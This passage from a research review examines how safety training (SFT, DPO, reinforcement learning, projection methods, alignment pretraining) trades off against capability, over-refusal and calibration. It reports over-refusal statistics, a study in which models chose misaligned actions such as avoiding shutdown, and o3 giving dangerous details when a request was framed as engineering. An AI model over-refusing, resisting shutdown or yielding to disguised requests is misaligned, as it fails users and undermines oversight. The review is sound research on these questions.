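The probe results may not be comparable across methods, because the researchers took the probe's examples from the version of UltraFeedback that each method had trained on. KTO's version labels single answers instead of pairs, so its probe may have had an easier task, and the single baseline score for each model can't correct for that. GRPO's improvement is harder to explain by differences in the data, because PPO used the same version and showed no improvement.

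The study also can't be used to rank SFT against preference optimisation, because it had no SFT arm and all three models had already learned to follow instructions. Training changed only the attention layers, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model. The probes tested only how easily they could read which of two answers people prefer. If a method made that easier to read but damaged the model's knowledge of chemistry, the probes would show only the improvement.

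In an earlier study, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make a GPT-2 model less toxic and concluded that it had learned to bypass the toxic abilities from pretraining without losing them. Sinha and colleagues summarise the finding as toxic features becoming harder to read in early layers and shifting to later ones. Lower probe accuracy can therefore mean that information has moved to layers the probe doesn't cover, rather than been removed. A model that only bypasses a harmful trait may also be easier to make harmful again than one that has lost it.

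### Supervised fine-tuning and DPO head to head

Behavioural tests compare the two methods more directly. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to apply safety training with SFT and with DPO to two base models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. HarmBench measures the share of harmful requests that succeed, GSM8K tests school maths, and XSTest measures the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model refuses.

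| Model | Training | HarmBench | GSM8K | MMLU | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None added | 50.3% | 50.3 | 65.4 | 0.8% |
| Llama | SFT | 17.0% | 45.8 | 63.8 | 18.8% |
| Llama | DPO | 17.0% | 49.5 | 65.5 | 2.8% |
| Qwen | None added | 34.0% | 83.1 | 74.2 | 5.2% |
| Qwen | SFT | 0.6% | 80.5 | 71.9 | 28.4% |
| Qwen | DPO | 0.0% | 86.8 | 74.0 | 34.8% |
| Mistral | None added | 39.6% | 33.4 | 53.7 | 0.8% |
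| Mistral | SFT | 0.6% | 30.6 | 53.3 | 7.6% |
| Mistral | DPO | 16.4% | 34.8 | 53.6 | 4.8% |

The Llama result is the easiest to interpret, because both methods made the model equally safe on HarmBench. SFT lowered its maths score by 4.5 points and DPO by less than one, and the SFT model refused almost seven times as many harmless requests as the DPO model. SFT lowered the maths score in all three models, while DPO raised it in two. But on HellaSwag, which asks for the plausible ending of a passage, SFT raised the score in all three models, and by more than DPO in two of them.

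Neither SFT nor DPO was consistently better on safety and over-refusal. SFT made Mistral much safer than DPO did on HarmBench, but the order reversed on the harmful half of XSTest, where 40% of requests succeeded after SFT and 26.5% after DPO. In Qwen, DPO refused more of the harmless requests, but it also cut success on the harmful ones from 61.5% to 1%, compared with 30.5% for SFT. Its higher over-refusal therefore partly reflects a stricter model overall.

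The two methods also used different data. SFT trained the model to imitate refusals from one dataset, while DPO used pairs of safe and harmful answers from another. Training a base model only on refusals could easily teach it to refuse too often, whatever the loss. The experiment therefore compares entire training procedures, and the difference between the losses may account for only part of the result.

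Yu and colleagues also searched each model for a refusal circuit, a small set of neurons that produces refusals even when every other neuron in the same type of layer is switched off. In the models before safety training, fewer than 1% of the neurons in those layers were enough. With only the circuit active, the models refused every harmful request in a test set, and with only the circuit switched off, they refused none. The reported rates cover only harmful requests, so the circuit may produce refusals without recognising harm.

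SFT gradually replaced some neurons in Llama's circuit with others. The researchers suggest that such changes spill over into neurons that other abilities need, which would explain the alignment tax. To test this, they let SFT change only the circuit found beforehand. Llama's maths score then fell by 1.4 points instead of 4.5, its over-refusal rate rose to only 1.6%, and the attack success rate on HarmBench dropped to 5.7%. But updating only an equal number of random neurons preserved maths just as well, with a loss of 1.3 points. So changing fewer weights seems to protect ability, while choosing the circuit seems mainly to improve safety. The researchers didn't track the circuit under DPO, so this account can't explain why SFT and DPO differ.

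Janiak and colleagues came closer to equal conditions in their tests of LLaMA-7B, because their preference methods shared a starting model and training data. These are the shares of harmful requests that the models answered, first on a test set resembling the training data and then on two others:

| Training | Familiar requests | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, without safety data | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
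| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

The first row isn't evidence about SFT as a safety method, since that model wasn't trained on the safety data. The other rows suggest that safety training with DPO and PPO generalises to unfamiliar requests better than training with ORPO. The researchers suspect that ORPO's imitation term is the cause, though they also gave ORPO eight times DPO's learning rate. KTO came third on the unfamiliar requests, although probes could read its preferences far more accurately than those of the other methods in the probe study. The two studies used different models, but this is another sign that probe accuracy predicts behaviour poorly.

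One small study found the opposite, with SFT doing better than DPO. Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, trained the 350-million-parameter model OPT-350M on Anthropic's preference data and used a reward model to grade its answers. The SFT model gave harmless answers to 48% of harmful prompts and helpful answers to 56% of ordinary ones, compared with 36% and 46% for the DPO model. Each figure is based on 50 prompts, so the gap in harmlessness is six answers. The training also differed, since SFT made two passes through the data and updated every weight, while DPO made one pass with LoRA.

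SFT followed by DPO gave the most helpful model, at 66%, which may be the study's most useful result. DPO can only change how likely a model is to give one answer over another, and a small base model may not yet be able to write a decent one. Developers usually run SFT and DPO one after the other, so the choice is often how much of each to use.

### Learning from the model's own answers

Differences in forgetting may also depend on who wrote the training answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that a model forgets less in reinforcement learning than in imitation because it trains on answers it wrote itself. They report that forgetting grows with the KL divergence between the trained and starting models, measured on the new task, and that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions where this divergence is small.

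A simple case shows why it would. Suppose the starting model $\pi_0$ gives a correct answer with total probability $p$, and training has to make every answer correct. For any new model $\pi$ that gives only correct answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid \text{correct})\big) - \log p$$

The last term is fixed, and the first is zero only if $\pi$ keeps the starting model's proportions among correct answers. The nearest solution is therefore the starting model with its wrong answers removed. Sampling from the model and reinforcing correct answers moves it towards this solution.

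Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time, by method B 9% and by method C 1%, and otherwise fails. Among models that always solve the problem, the one closest to the original uses the three methods 75%, 22.5% and 2.5% of the time, at a KL divergence of $-\ln 0.4 = 0.92$ from the original. A model that successfully imitates a human demonstrator who always uses method C also solves the problem every time, but its divergence is $-\ln 0.01 = 4.6$, about five times as large.

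This fits the earlier finding that reasoning models degraded less when researchers first reworked the safety data to resemble the models' own output. It also suggests that SFT need not cause more forgetting, since developers can choose demonstrations the model might have written itself.

The argument has limits for safety training. If a model refuses a certain request once in 10,000 attempts, its own samples will almost never contain a refusal to reinforce. Low divergence on harmful prompts also doesn't guarantee good behaviour on harmless ones. In the *SAVeR²* experiments, reinforcement learning with safety rewards preserved a reasoning model's task scores but sharply increased over-refusal.

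InstructGPT is a clear counterexample to any general rule that training on a model's own answers does less harm than SFT. Its PPO stage trained on the model's own answers, yet lowered reading scores much more than SFT had. That stage optimised the scores of a learned reward model, which can keep moving a model away from its starting point long after its answers are good enough. In the simple case above, the reward only separates right answers from wrong ones, so the model has nothing more to gain once its answers are right.

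DPO falls between imitation and reinforcement learning. Its preference pairs are fixed before training, and other models often wrote them, so nothing in the method favours answers the model would have given. But its updates weaken as the gap in log-probability between the two answers widens. With $\beta = 0.1$, they shrink to a tenth of their initial strength once training has widened the gap by about 30. SFT keeps updating the model until it reproduces the demonstration, so DPO may stop sooner, though it can also reach that gap by making both answers less likely. If the starting model generated the pairs, DPO should behave more like reinforcement learning, at least early in training.

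In the probe study, the source of the training data didn't predict a method's effect. PPO and GRPO both used the model's own answers, but one left unchanged how easily probes could read preferences and the other increased it sharply. Among the methods that used fixed data, SimPO left it unchanged, KTO increased it and DPO reduced it.

### How far a ranking holds

The evidence modestly favours DPO over refusal-only SFT for preserving maths and general knowledge, at least in 7- and 8-billion-parameter models trained with LoRA. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, however, DPO and SFT made Llama3.1-8B-Instruct about equally safe, but DPO impaired its ability to follow precise instructions far more. The ranking can thus reverse with a different test, dataset or starting model, even among models of the same size.

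Chance may explain some of the disagreement too. When Yu and colleagues repeated their restricted training four times, success on HarmBench varied with a standard deviation of 2.4 to 7 points, depending on the model and the method. Their comparison of ordinary SFT and DPO has only one figure for each, so a gap of a few points in safety could be due to chance.

SFT and preference optimisation cannot yet be ranked by their effects on internal representations, because none of the studies measured both in the same way. The studies of SFT measured drift, while the main study of preference methods measured how easily preferences could be read from the representations. A fair test would train several copies of one model on the same prompts. SFT would imitate the preferred answers, DPO would use pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and reinforcement learning would use a reward model fitted to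 those pairs. The test would tune each method's learning rate, stop training each copy at the same level of safety, and repeat the runs. Training further copies on preferences unrelated to safety would show how much of any damage comes from the safety data.

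## Reducing the cost by restricting what safety training changes

Ideally, safety training would change only how a model answers harmful requests. But the same weights produce all of the model's answers, so developers have to protect its other abilities deliberately. They can do this by choosing the training data, changing how training updates the weights, or adjusting the weights after training.

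### Mixing pretraining text into RLHF

A model forgets less if it keeps practising what it learned first. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the usual RLHF objective and called the result PPO-ptx:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}\big) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

The new term is the negative of the log loss on pretraining text, weighted by $\gamma$. Unlike the KL penalty, it directly penalises the model for getting worse at predicting ordinary text.

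Adding pretraining text cut the largest model's performance loss from 20.6 points to 4.4 on SQuAD and from 14.8 to 4.6 on translation, but only from 14.5 to 12.3 on DROP. On all three tests, the model ended up within about three points of the SFT model, so the remaining loss was roughly what SFT had already caused.

Labelers liked the answers about equally well with and without the pretraining text, but adding it reduced the model's gain on TruthfulQA by about six points. Ouyang and colleagues warn that pretraining text can also bring back bad behaviour found in that text, and suggest filtering out toxic passages. InstructGPT still followed most harmful instructions, so this experiment can't show whether adding pretraining text reduces losses from refusal training.

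### Averaging the weights from before and after

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, trained OpenLLaMA-3B to follow instructions, then applied RLHF with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In each round, the model wrote several answers to every prompt and then trained on the one a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading scores kept falling, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

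Their most effective remedy needs no further training. It interpolates between the weights before RLHF, $\theta_0$, and those after it, $\theta$:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

Early stopping, penalties on weight changes, LoRA and distillation from the old model also reduced forgetting, but all of them lowered the reward. Averaging lowered it too, but gave a better trade-off between forgetting and reward than nearly all the others. It also beat replaying pretraining text on two of three groups of benchmarks, even when there was four times as much replayed text as RLHF data. That was still only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

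Averaging the weights from before and after safety training could help if the loss of ability grows with the square of the distance the weights move, while the reward grows in proportion to that distance. A model halfway back would then keep half the reward gain but lose only a quarter as much ability. Another explanation, from Lin and colleagues, is that the two models rely on partly different features, each of them unreliable, and the average can use both sets. They expect the greatest benefit in early layers, where different tasks share basic information about words. Averaging only those layers raised both the reward and the benchmark scores.

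They therefore also tried dividing the model into blocks of layers, each with its own $\alpha$, and searching for the values that give the highest reward without increasing the overall tax. This improved the trade-off further and also worked in Mistral-7B.

### Removing the harmful part of each update

Averaging undoes part of the training after the fact. Sun and colleagues instead change each update as it happens. They take up to 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 about truthfulness, and compute the gradient of the loss on each set. These gradients are the directions in which general ability worsens fastest. After making them perpendicular and scaling them to length 1, which gives $u_1$ and $u_2$, they subtract their share from the safety gradient $g$:

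$$\tilde g = g - (g\cdot u_1)\,u_1 - (g\cdot u_2)\,u_2, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\tilde g$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient of the general loss is $(1, 0)$, which is the protected direction, and the safety gradient is $(-3, 4)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, an ordinary step moves the weights by $(0.3, -0.4)$. To a first approximation, the safety loss falls by 2.5 and the general loss rises by 0.3. Projection changes the safety gradient to $(0, 4)$ and the step to $(0, -0.4)$. To the same approximation, the safety loss falls by only 1.6, but the general loss stays the same.

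Now suppose the safety gradient is $(3, 4)$. An ordinary step would reduce both losses, but projection still removes the first component, and with it the improvement in general ability. To this approximation, the method can therefore prevent a tax on the protected losses but can't reduce them. A rule that projected only when the two gradients conflict would keep the improvement.

The approximation holds only for small steps, because the gradients change as the weights move. Sun and colleagues recomputed the protected directions every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 in SFT. When they never recomputed them in DPO, Qwen scored 1.5% instead of 3.4% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

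The same study also tested averaging, LoRA and a form of replay, which added 10,000 general examples to the 10,000 safety examples. The table shows the results for SFT, with higher scores better on every measure. AdvGLUE measures how well a model understands sentences altered to mislead it.

| Training | Llama StrongREJECT | Llama IFEval | Llama AdvGLUE | Qwen StrongREJECT | Qwen IFEval | Qwen AdvGLUE |
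|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 56.6 | 67.3 | 46.3 | 44.8 | 64.3 | 77.6 |
| SFT on safety data | 97.3 | 57.1 | 41.9 | 90.5 | 57.3 | 69.5 |
| With general data | 71.4 | 58.6 | 42.5 | 70.4 | 53.4 | 75.4 |
| With averaging | 77.3 | 64.0 | 44.9 | 66.7 | 61.7 | 73.8 |
| With LoRA | 96.6 | 51.2 | 40.7 | 95.5 | 51.4 | 69.8 |
| With projection | 94.8 | 60.3 | 43.6 | 87.4 | 63.0 | 69.7 |

Averaging recovered about two thirds of the loss on IFEval in both models but removed about half of the safety gain. Projection removed only 6–7% of that gain, and recovered 82% of the IFEval loss in Qwen but only 31% in Llama. LoRA made instruction-following worse than ordinary SFT did, so limiting the number of trainable parameters isn't enough by itself. Adding general data reduced safety a good deal and more than doubled the training time, while projection increased it by about 60%.

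Projection barely reduced Qwen's eight-point loss on AdvGLUE. The method protects only abilities that the reference examples represent, and neither set of examples resembled that test. In a DPO experiment, truthfulness examples alone restored Qwen's SimpleQA score almost completely, while helpfulness examples alone had little effect on it.

Sun and colleagues' headline figure overstates the benefit of projection. They report that when Llama went through SFT and then DPO, projection raised the average percentage change across ten scores from 19.7 to 33.0. Projection also raised the model's SimpleQA score from 0.3% to 3.3%. Because the original score was 1.9%, those three points count as a relative change of 158%, which adds 15.8 points to the average, more than the whole 13.3-point improvement.

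### Protecting the output of every layer

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, use a stricter kind of projection, which they call NSPO. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$. Let the columns of $K$ be the inputs that the layer receives when the model reads general text. If safety training changes the weights by $\Delta$, and $\Delta K = 0$, then

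$$(W + \Delta)K = WK$$

and the layer's output on that text stays exactly the same. To find such changes, the researchers decompose $KK^{T}$ into eigenvectors, keep the ones with eigenvalues near zero as the columns of $\hat U$, and multiply each gradient by $\hat U \hat U^{T}$.

In two dimensions, suppose general text produces inputs only along $(1, 0)$. The projection then turns a weight gradient of $(-3, 4)$ into $(0, 4)$. The update leaves the output for an input of $(5, 0)$ unchanged, but it changes the output for a harmful prompt with an input of $(1, 2)$. This movement at right angles to capability is tax-free safety in Young's geometric theory. Real inputs spread at least a little in every direction, so Niu and colleagues treat eigenvalues below 0.0005 as zero, which makes the protection approximate.

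They built $K$ from 1,000 examples of common sense, maths and code, then trained two chat models with GRPO, using a safety classifier's score as the reward. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench fell from 7.5% to 0.2%, and the average over seven capability tests fell from 43.6 to 43.0. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, and the capability average rose from 58.9 to 59.1. For comparison, DPO on safety labels lowered Llama's GSM8K score from 75.4 to 62.6. The largest loss under NSPO was on AlpacaEval, a test of following general instructions, where Llama's score fell from 96.2 to 93.2.

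NSPO has no KL penalty, and another experiment supports leaving it out. GRPO without the penalty or projection made the models safe but damaged their other abilities. Adding the penalty prevented most of that damage but also most of the gain in safety. A KL penalty penalizes every change in the answers, including the change from complying with a harmful request to refusing it, while projection blocks only changes that affect general text.

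Safety training could cause over-refusal that the 14 tests miss, because none of them uses harmless requests that sound dangerous. A reward based only on safety gives the maximum score for refusing such requests, and reinforcement learning with safety rewards did cause over-refusal in the *SAVeR²* experiments.

### Safety answers that the model writes itself

Earlier experiments suggested that part of the tax comes from training on text unlike the model's own. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, avoid such text. They add an instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. The model writes its reasoning and refusal, and a separate classifier discards any unsafe answers. The researchers then remove the instruction and fine-tune the model to give the same refusal without it. The training data also includes the model's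 ordinary answers to harmless prompts.

The study tested seven reasoning models. The safety score below is the average of three harmful-answer rates and the refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts, so lower is better. The reasoning score is the average score on three maths tests and the science test GPQA.

| Model | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
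| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2 | 29.7 | 45.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.3 | 17.4 | 64.9 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 | 5.1 | 74.5 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 | 4.5 | 76.1 | 78.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 50.2 | 42.2 | 53.8 | 57.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.7 | 29.5 | 69.2 | 69.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.1 | 19.1 | 67.7 | 67.6 |

Reasoning scores fell by at most one point, and no model refused more than 6.4% of the harmless XSTest prompts. The method took about three hours for the smallest Qwen model, compared with 21 for GRPO. But several models remained far from safe. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model still gave harmful answers to about a quarter of the prompts on all three tests. Training it on STAR-1, whose reasoning comes from a larger model, made it safer.

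ThinkSafe's self-written data was much more familiar to Qwen3-1.7B than STAR-1 was, with a perplexity of 1.55 compared with 7.35. But the model's reasoning score was slightly higher after training on STAR-1 (65.0) than after ThinkSafe (64.4). Low perplexity therefore isn't necessary for preserving reasoning, and ThinkSafe's advantage in this case was better safety.

Training on unfamiliar data can still greatly reduce a model's reasoning performance. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points, to about 42, when the researchers trained it on answers from the similarly sized DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek model scored 53.8, so imitating a weaker model does not fully explain the drop.

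ThinkSafe requires a model that can already recognise harm and refuse when told to, so a base model without any safety training might not write usable refusals.

### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

All of these methods assume that the model should learn to refuse, but refusals can fit the problem badly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes how OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details when a question about igniting a firework compound was worded like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information. Refusal training had taught the model to judge the apparent intent of the prompt, which a user can disguise.

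OpenAI's alternative judges the answer. In reinforcement learning, one grader scores its safety $s$ from 0 to 1, another scores its helpfulness $h$ from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Suppose a request is too dangerous to answer in full. A complete answer might score $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal with $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$ gets 0.1, while a refusal that explains the danger and suggests a safe alternative might get 0.6. Training based only on whether the model refuses would reward both refusals equally.

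In the controlled comparison, human reviewers rated 90% of this model's answers safe, against 87% for its counterpart trained to refuse. They found its answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the counterpart's in 30%. On malicious prompts, an automatic grader also scored it over a point higher for helpfulness on a 1-to-4 scale. That result is less impressive because the scale favours this style of answer by design: a bare refusal scores 1 and an answer with good alternatives scores 3. On harmless prompts, where over-refusal matters most, the gain was small.

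One drawback was a small drop in safety on malicious requests about illegal activity, though the unsafe answers tended to be less harmful than the twin's. The evaluation covers only safety-related prompts, so it doesn't show how the change affects maths or coding.

### Putting alignment data into pretraining

Developers can also intervene during pretraining, before the model becomes an assistant whose abilities safety training could degrade. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. About 1% of one model's data was synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, about AI systems that behave well when the stakes are high. The researchers then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios, for instance whether an AI should avoid being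 shut down.

The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the added documents did so 9% of the time. Those documents covered the same scenarios as the test, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on a separate set of scenarios with no matching documents. Removing most discussion of AI from the data helped less, lowering the rate from 45% to 31%. The difference between the ordinary model and the one trained with the added documents remained after identical post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the added documents.

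After post-training, the ordinary model averaged 49% on seven capability tests, and the model trained with the added documents averaged 45%. The second model's largest losses were 11 points each on ARC Easy, which tests simple science, and PIQA, which tests physical common sense. Models given the documents only in the last tenth of training, or in a short extra stage at the end, averaged 47% and lost six points on MMLU.

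Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax, but it is larger than the average losses under NSPO or ThinkSafe. Its cause is also unclear. They trained each model only once and reported no capability scores for a model trained on an equal amount of synthetic text about a neutral subject. They note that the developers of their web data had tuned that data on several of the same capability tests, so adding almost anything might lower the scores. The results also concern which of two options a model says an AI should choose, and a model that answers well might still comply with harmful requests.

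### Whether any method made models more capable

Some scores rose. InstructGPT trained with added pretraining text beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but extra training on ordinary text should help a model choose how a passage continues, which is what HellaSwag tests. NSPO's 0.2-point gain on Qwen is too small to mean much.

ThinkSafe provides the strongest evidence for a negative tax, with average reasoning scores rising in four of seven models by up to 3.5 points, but these gains may not all reflect better reasoning. In Qwen3-8B, all six safety methods that Lee and colleagues tested raised the average by about two points or more, including DirectRefusal, which teaches a model to stop thinking after one sentence. Every method raised the GPQA score from 50.7 to between 57 and 62. Such different methods are unlikely to have improved scientific reasoning by similar amounts, so the original model may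 have lost points for reasons other than weak reasoning, such as the form or length of its answers. In the smallest DeepSeek model, most of the gain came from the AIME competition, which has only 30 problems.

ThinkSafe's harmless examples could also have caused some of the improvement. Training a copy of each model on those examples alone would show how much the refusals add. Without that comparison, the results support the claim that the loss is smaller, often close to zero, but not that safety training itself produces a gain. A calibration objective that only kept benchmark scores steady would therefore be no better than the existing remedies.

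## How post-training makes models overconfident

The remedies so far aim to preserve benchmark scores. But a model can keep all its accuracy and still lose the ability to indicate reliably which answers are likely to be wrong, and its users need that information.

### What calibration measures

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, although its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong.

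The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into bins by confidence, compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

If a model gives 60 answers with 95% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and 40 answers with 55% confidence and gets 50% right, its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

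ECE depends on how researchers choose the bins, and a model can bring it to zero by reporting its overall accuracy on every question. A proper scoring rule is harder to satisfy, because its expected value is best only when the model reports the true probability. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence $q$ and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected score is

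$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $q = p$. Log loss is also a proper scoring rule.

Results also depend on how confidence is measured. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the token "B" is also the probability of the answer. In free text, the same answer can be written as different strings of tokens, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sample 50 answers to each question, group them by meaning and use the share of the largest group as the confidence figure. Other researchers use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which overstates the probability of the whole string. For example, a three-token answer with a mean of 0.95 has a probability of only 0.86.

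A model can also state its confidence in words, as in "I am 80% sure". The model generates this figure the same way it generates other text, and the figure needn't match either kind of probability, but it is often the only measure of confidence a user sees.

### The calibration part of log loss

Take a model that answers yes-or-no questions, always gives its chosen answer a probability of 99%, and is right 70% of the time. Its log loss is

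$$-0.7\ln 0.99 - 0.3\ln 0.01 = 1.39$$

If it gave the same answers a probability of 70%, its log loss would be 0.61. A third model could do better still by being 90% confident on half the questions and 50% confident on the rest, and right that often in each half:

| Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% on every question | 70% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 70% on every question | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
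| 90% on half, 50% on half | 70% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.51 |

In general, if $a(c)$ is the fraction of answers that are right at confidence $c$, the expected log loss on such questions is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(a(c)\,\|\,c)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[H(a(c))\big]$$

where $\mathrm{KL}$ compares the two chances of being right and $H$ is the entropy of a right-or-wrong outcome. The first term is the calibration part. It accounts for 0.78 of the first model's loss, and a developer could remove it by relabelling 99% as 70%, without teaching the model anything. Lowering the second term takes knowledge, since the model has to get more questions right or better distinguish the ones it gets right.

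Some of the increase in perplexity from post-training should therefore be reversible, but not all of it, because chat models also ranked the right next word lower than their base models did, and adjusting a model's confidence doesn't change how it ranks words.

### Why base models tend to be calibrated

Nakkiran and colleagues use the link between calibration and log loss to explain why pretraining produces calibrated models without explicitly aiming to. If a model is 70% confident in its answers to a set of questions but only 60% are right, shifting some probability away from those answers would lower its log loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no such adjustment of its confidence can lower the loss. They assume that pretraining finds all the adjustments that are easy to learn.

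To learn good calibration, a model has to be able to predict, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to give each answer. That is plausible when the question asks for a capital city, but much less so when it requires a long calculation. The theory therefore predicts good calibration in base models that answer directly. It does not predict this for models that reason first or models trained with a reward.

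In more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with under a billion parameters. Many of the post-trained models were not, and they were usually overconfident. Post-training isn't the only cause of miscalibration, though. When base models reasoned step by step, they became *under*confident on school maths, because their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of their answers.

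### How rewards inflate confidence

RLHF has no comparable pressure towards calibration. Suppose a group of questions look alike to the model, answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for 40%, and the starting model gives the answers those probabilities. As in the earlier example with a 60/40 split, if A's reward is one point higher than B's and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy gives A a probability of over 99.99%, but A is still right only 60% of the time.

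A faithful reward causes the same problem in a milder form. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers 0, A earns 0.6 on average and B earns 0.4. The gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of A by $e^2$, which raises its probability to 92%. With no KL penalty, the probability goes to 100%, because always giving the likelier answer earns the most. That is a sensible way to choose an answer, but the model's probabilities no longer reflect B's 40% chance of being right.

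*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a related effect on opinions, called preference collapse. If 51% of labelers prefer one answer and 49% the other, a policy that maximises reward alone gives the majority's answer every time. The KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent this. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the optimal policy gives the majority's answer 60% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and 98% at $\beta = 0.01$. The penalty also carries over any imbalance in the starting model. Xiao and colleagues match the labelers' split exactly by replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus, but this doesn't guarantee calibration, because the share of people who prefer an answer can differ from the probability that it is correct.

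Rewards can also favour confident wording. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites work by Leng and colleagues which found that reward models often score confident answers higher whether or not they are correct. If a reward model scored "It is certainly Paris" half a point above "I think it's Paris", that difference would multiply the odds of the first wording by about 150 at $\beta = 0.1$.

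DPO can inflate confidence too. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that its gradient never reaches zero, however far training has widened the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer. The updates weaken as the gap grows, so the effect should depend on how long training lasts. In the paper's experiments, as Mistral-7B trained repeatedly on preference pairs, its ECE on factual questions rose from 0.28 after the first pass to 0.41 after the tenth, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%.

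### The damage in released models

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, argue that the alignment tax should include lost calibration. They compared base models with their officially released instruction-tuned versions on MMLU-Pro, a harder form of the MMLU exam with up to ten options per question:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
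|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9 | 29.8 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4 | 39.8 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4 | 47.8 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7 | 28.1 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6 | 43.1 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7 | 37.7 | 0.06 | 0.19 |

Accuracy moved by a few points in either direction, while calibration became much worse in every model. If Gemma-3-27B was overconfident throughout, an ECE of 0.48 at 47.8% accuracy means that it was about 96% confident on average and wrong more than half the time. Post-training harmed Llama's calibration far less, so the damage depends on the developer's recipe. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't isolate the effect of safety data.

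Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether the chat format or the weights make instruction-tuned models less calibrated. They compared six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on MMLU, measuring ECE over all four options of each question. The base models averaged 0.06. The instruction-tuned models averaged 0.19 with the same plain prompt and 0.22 with their chat template, so most of the increase came from the weights.

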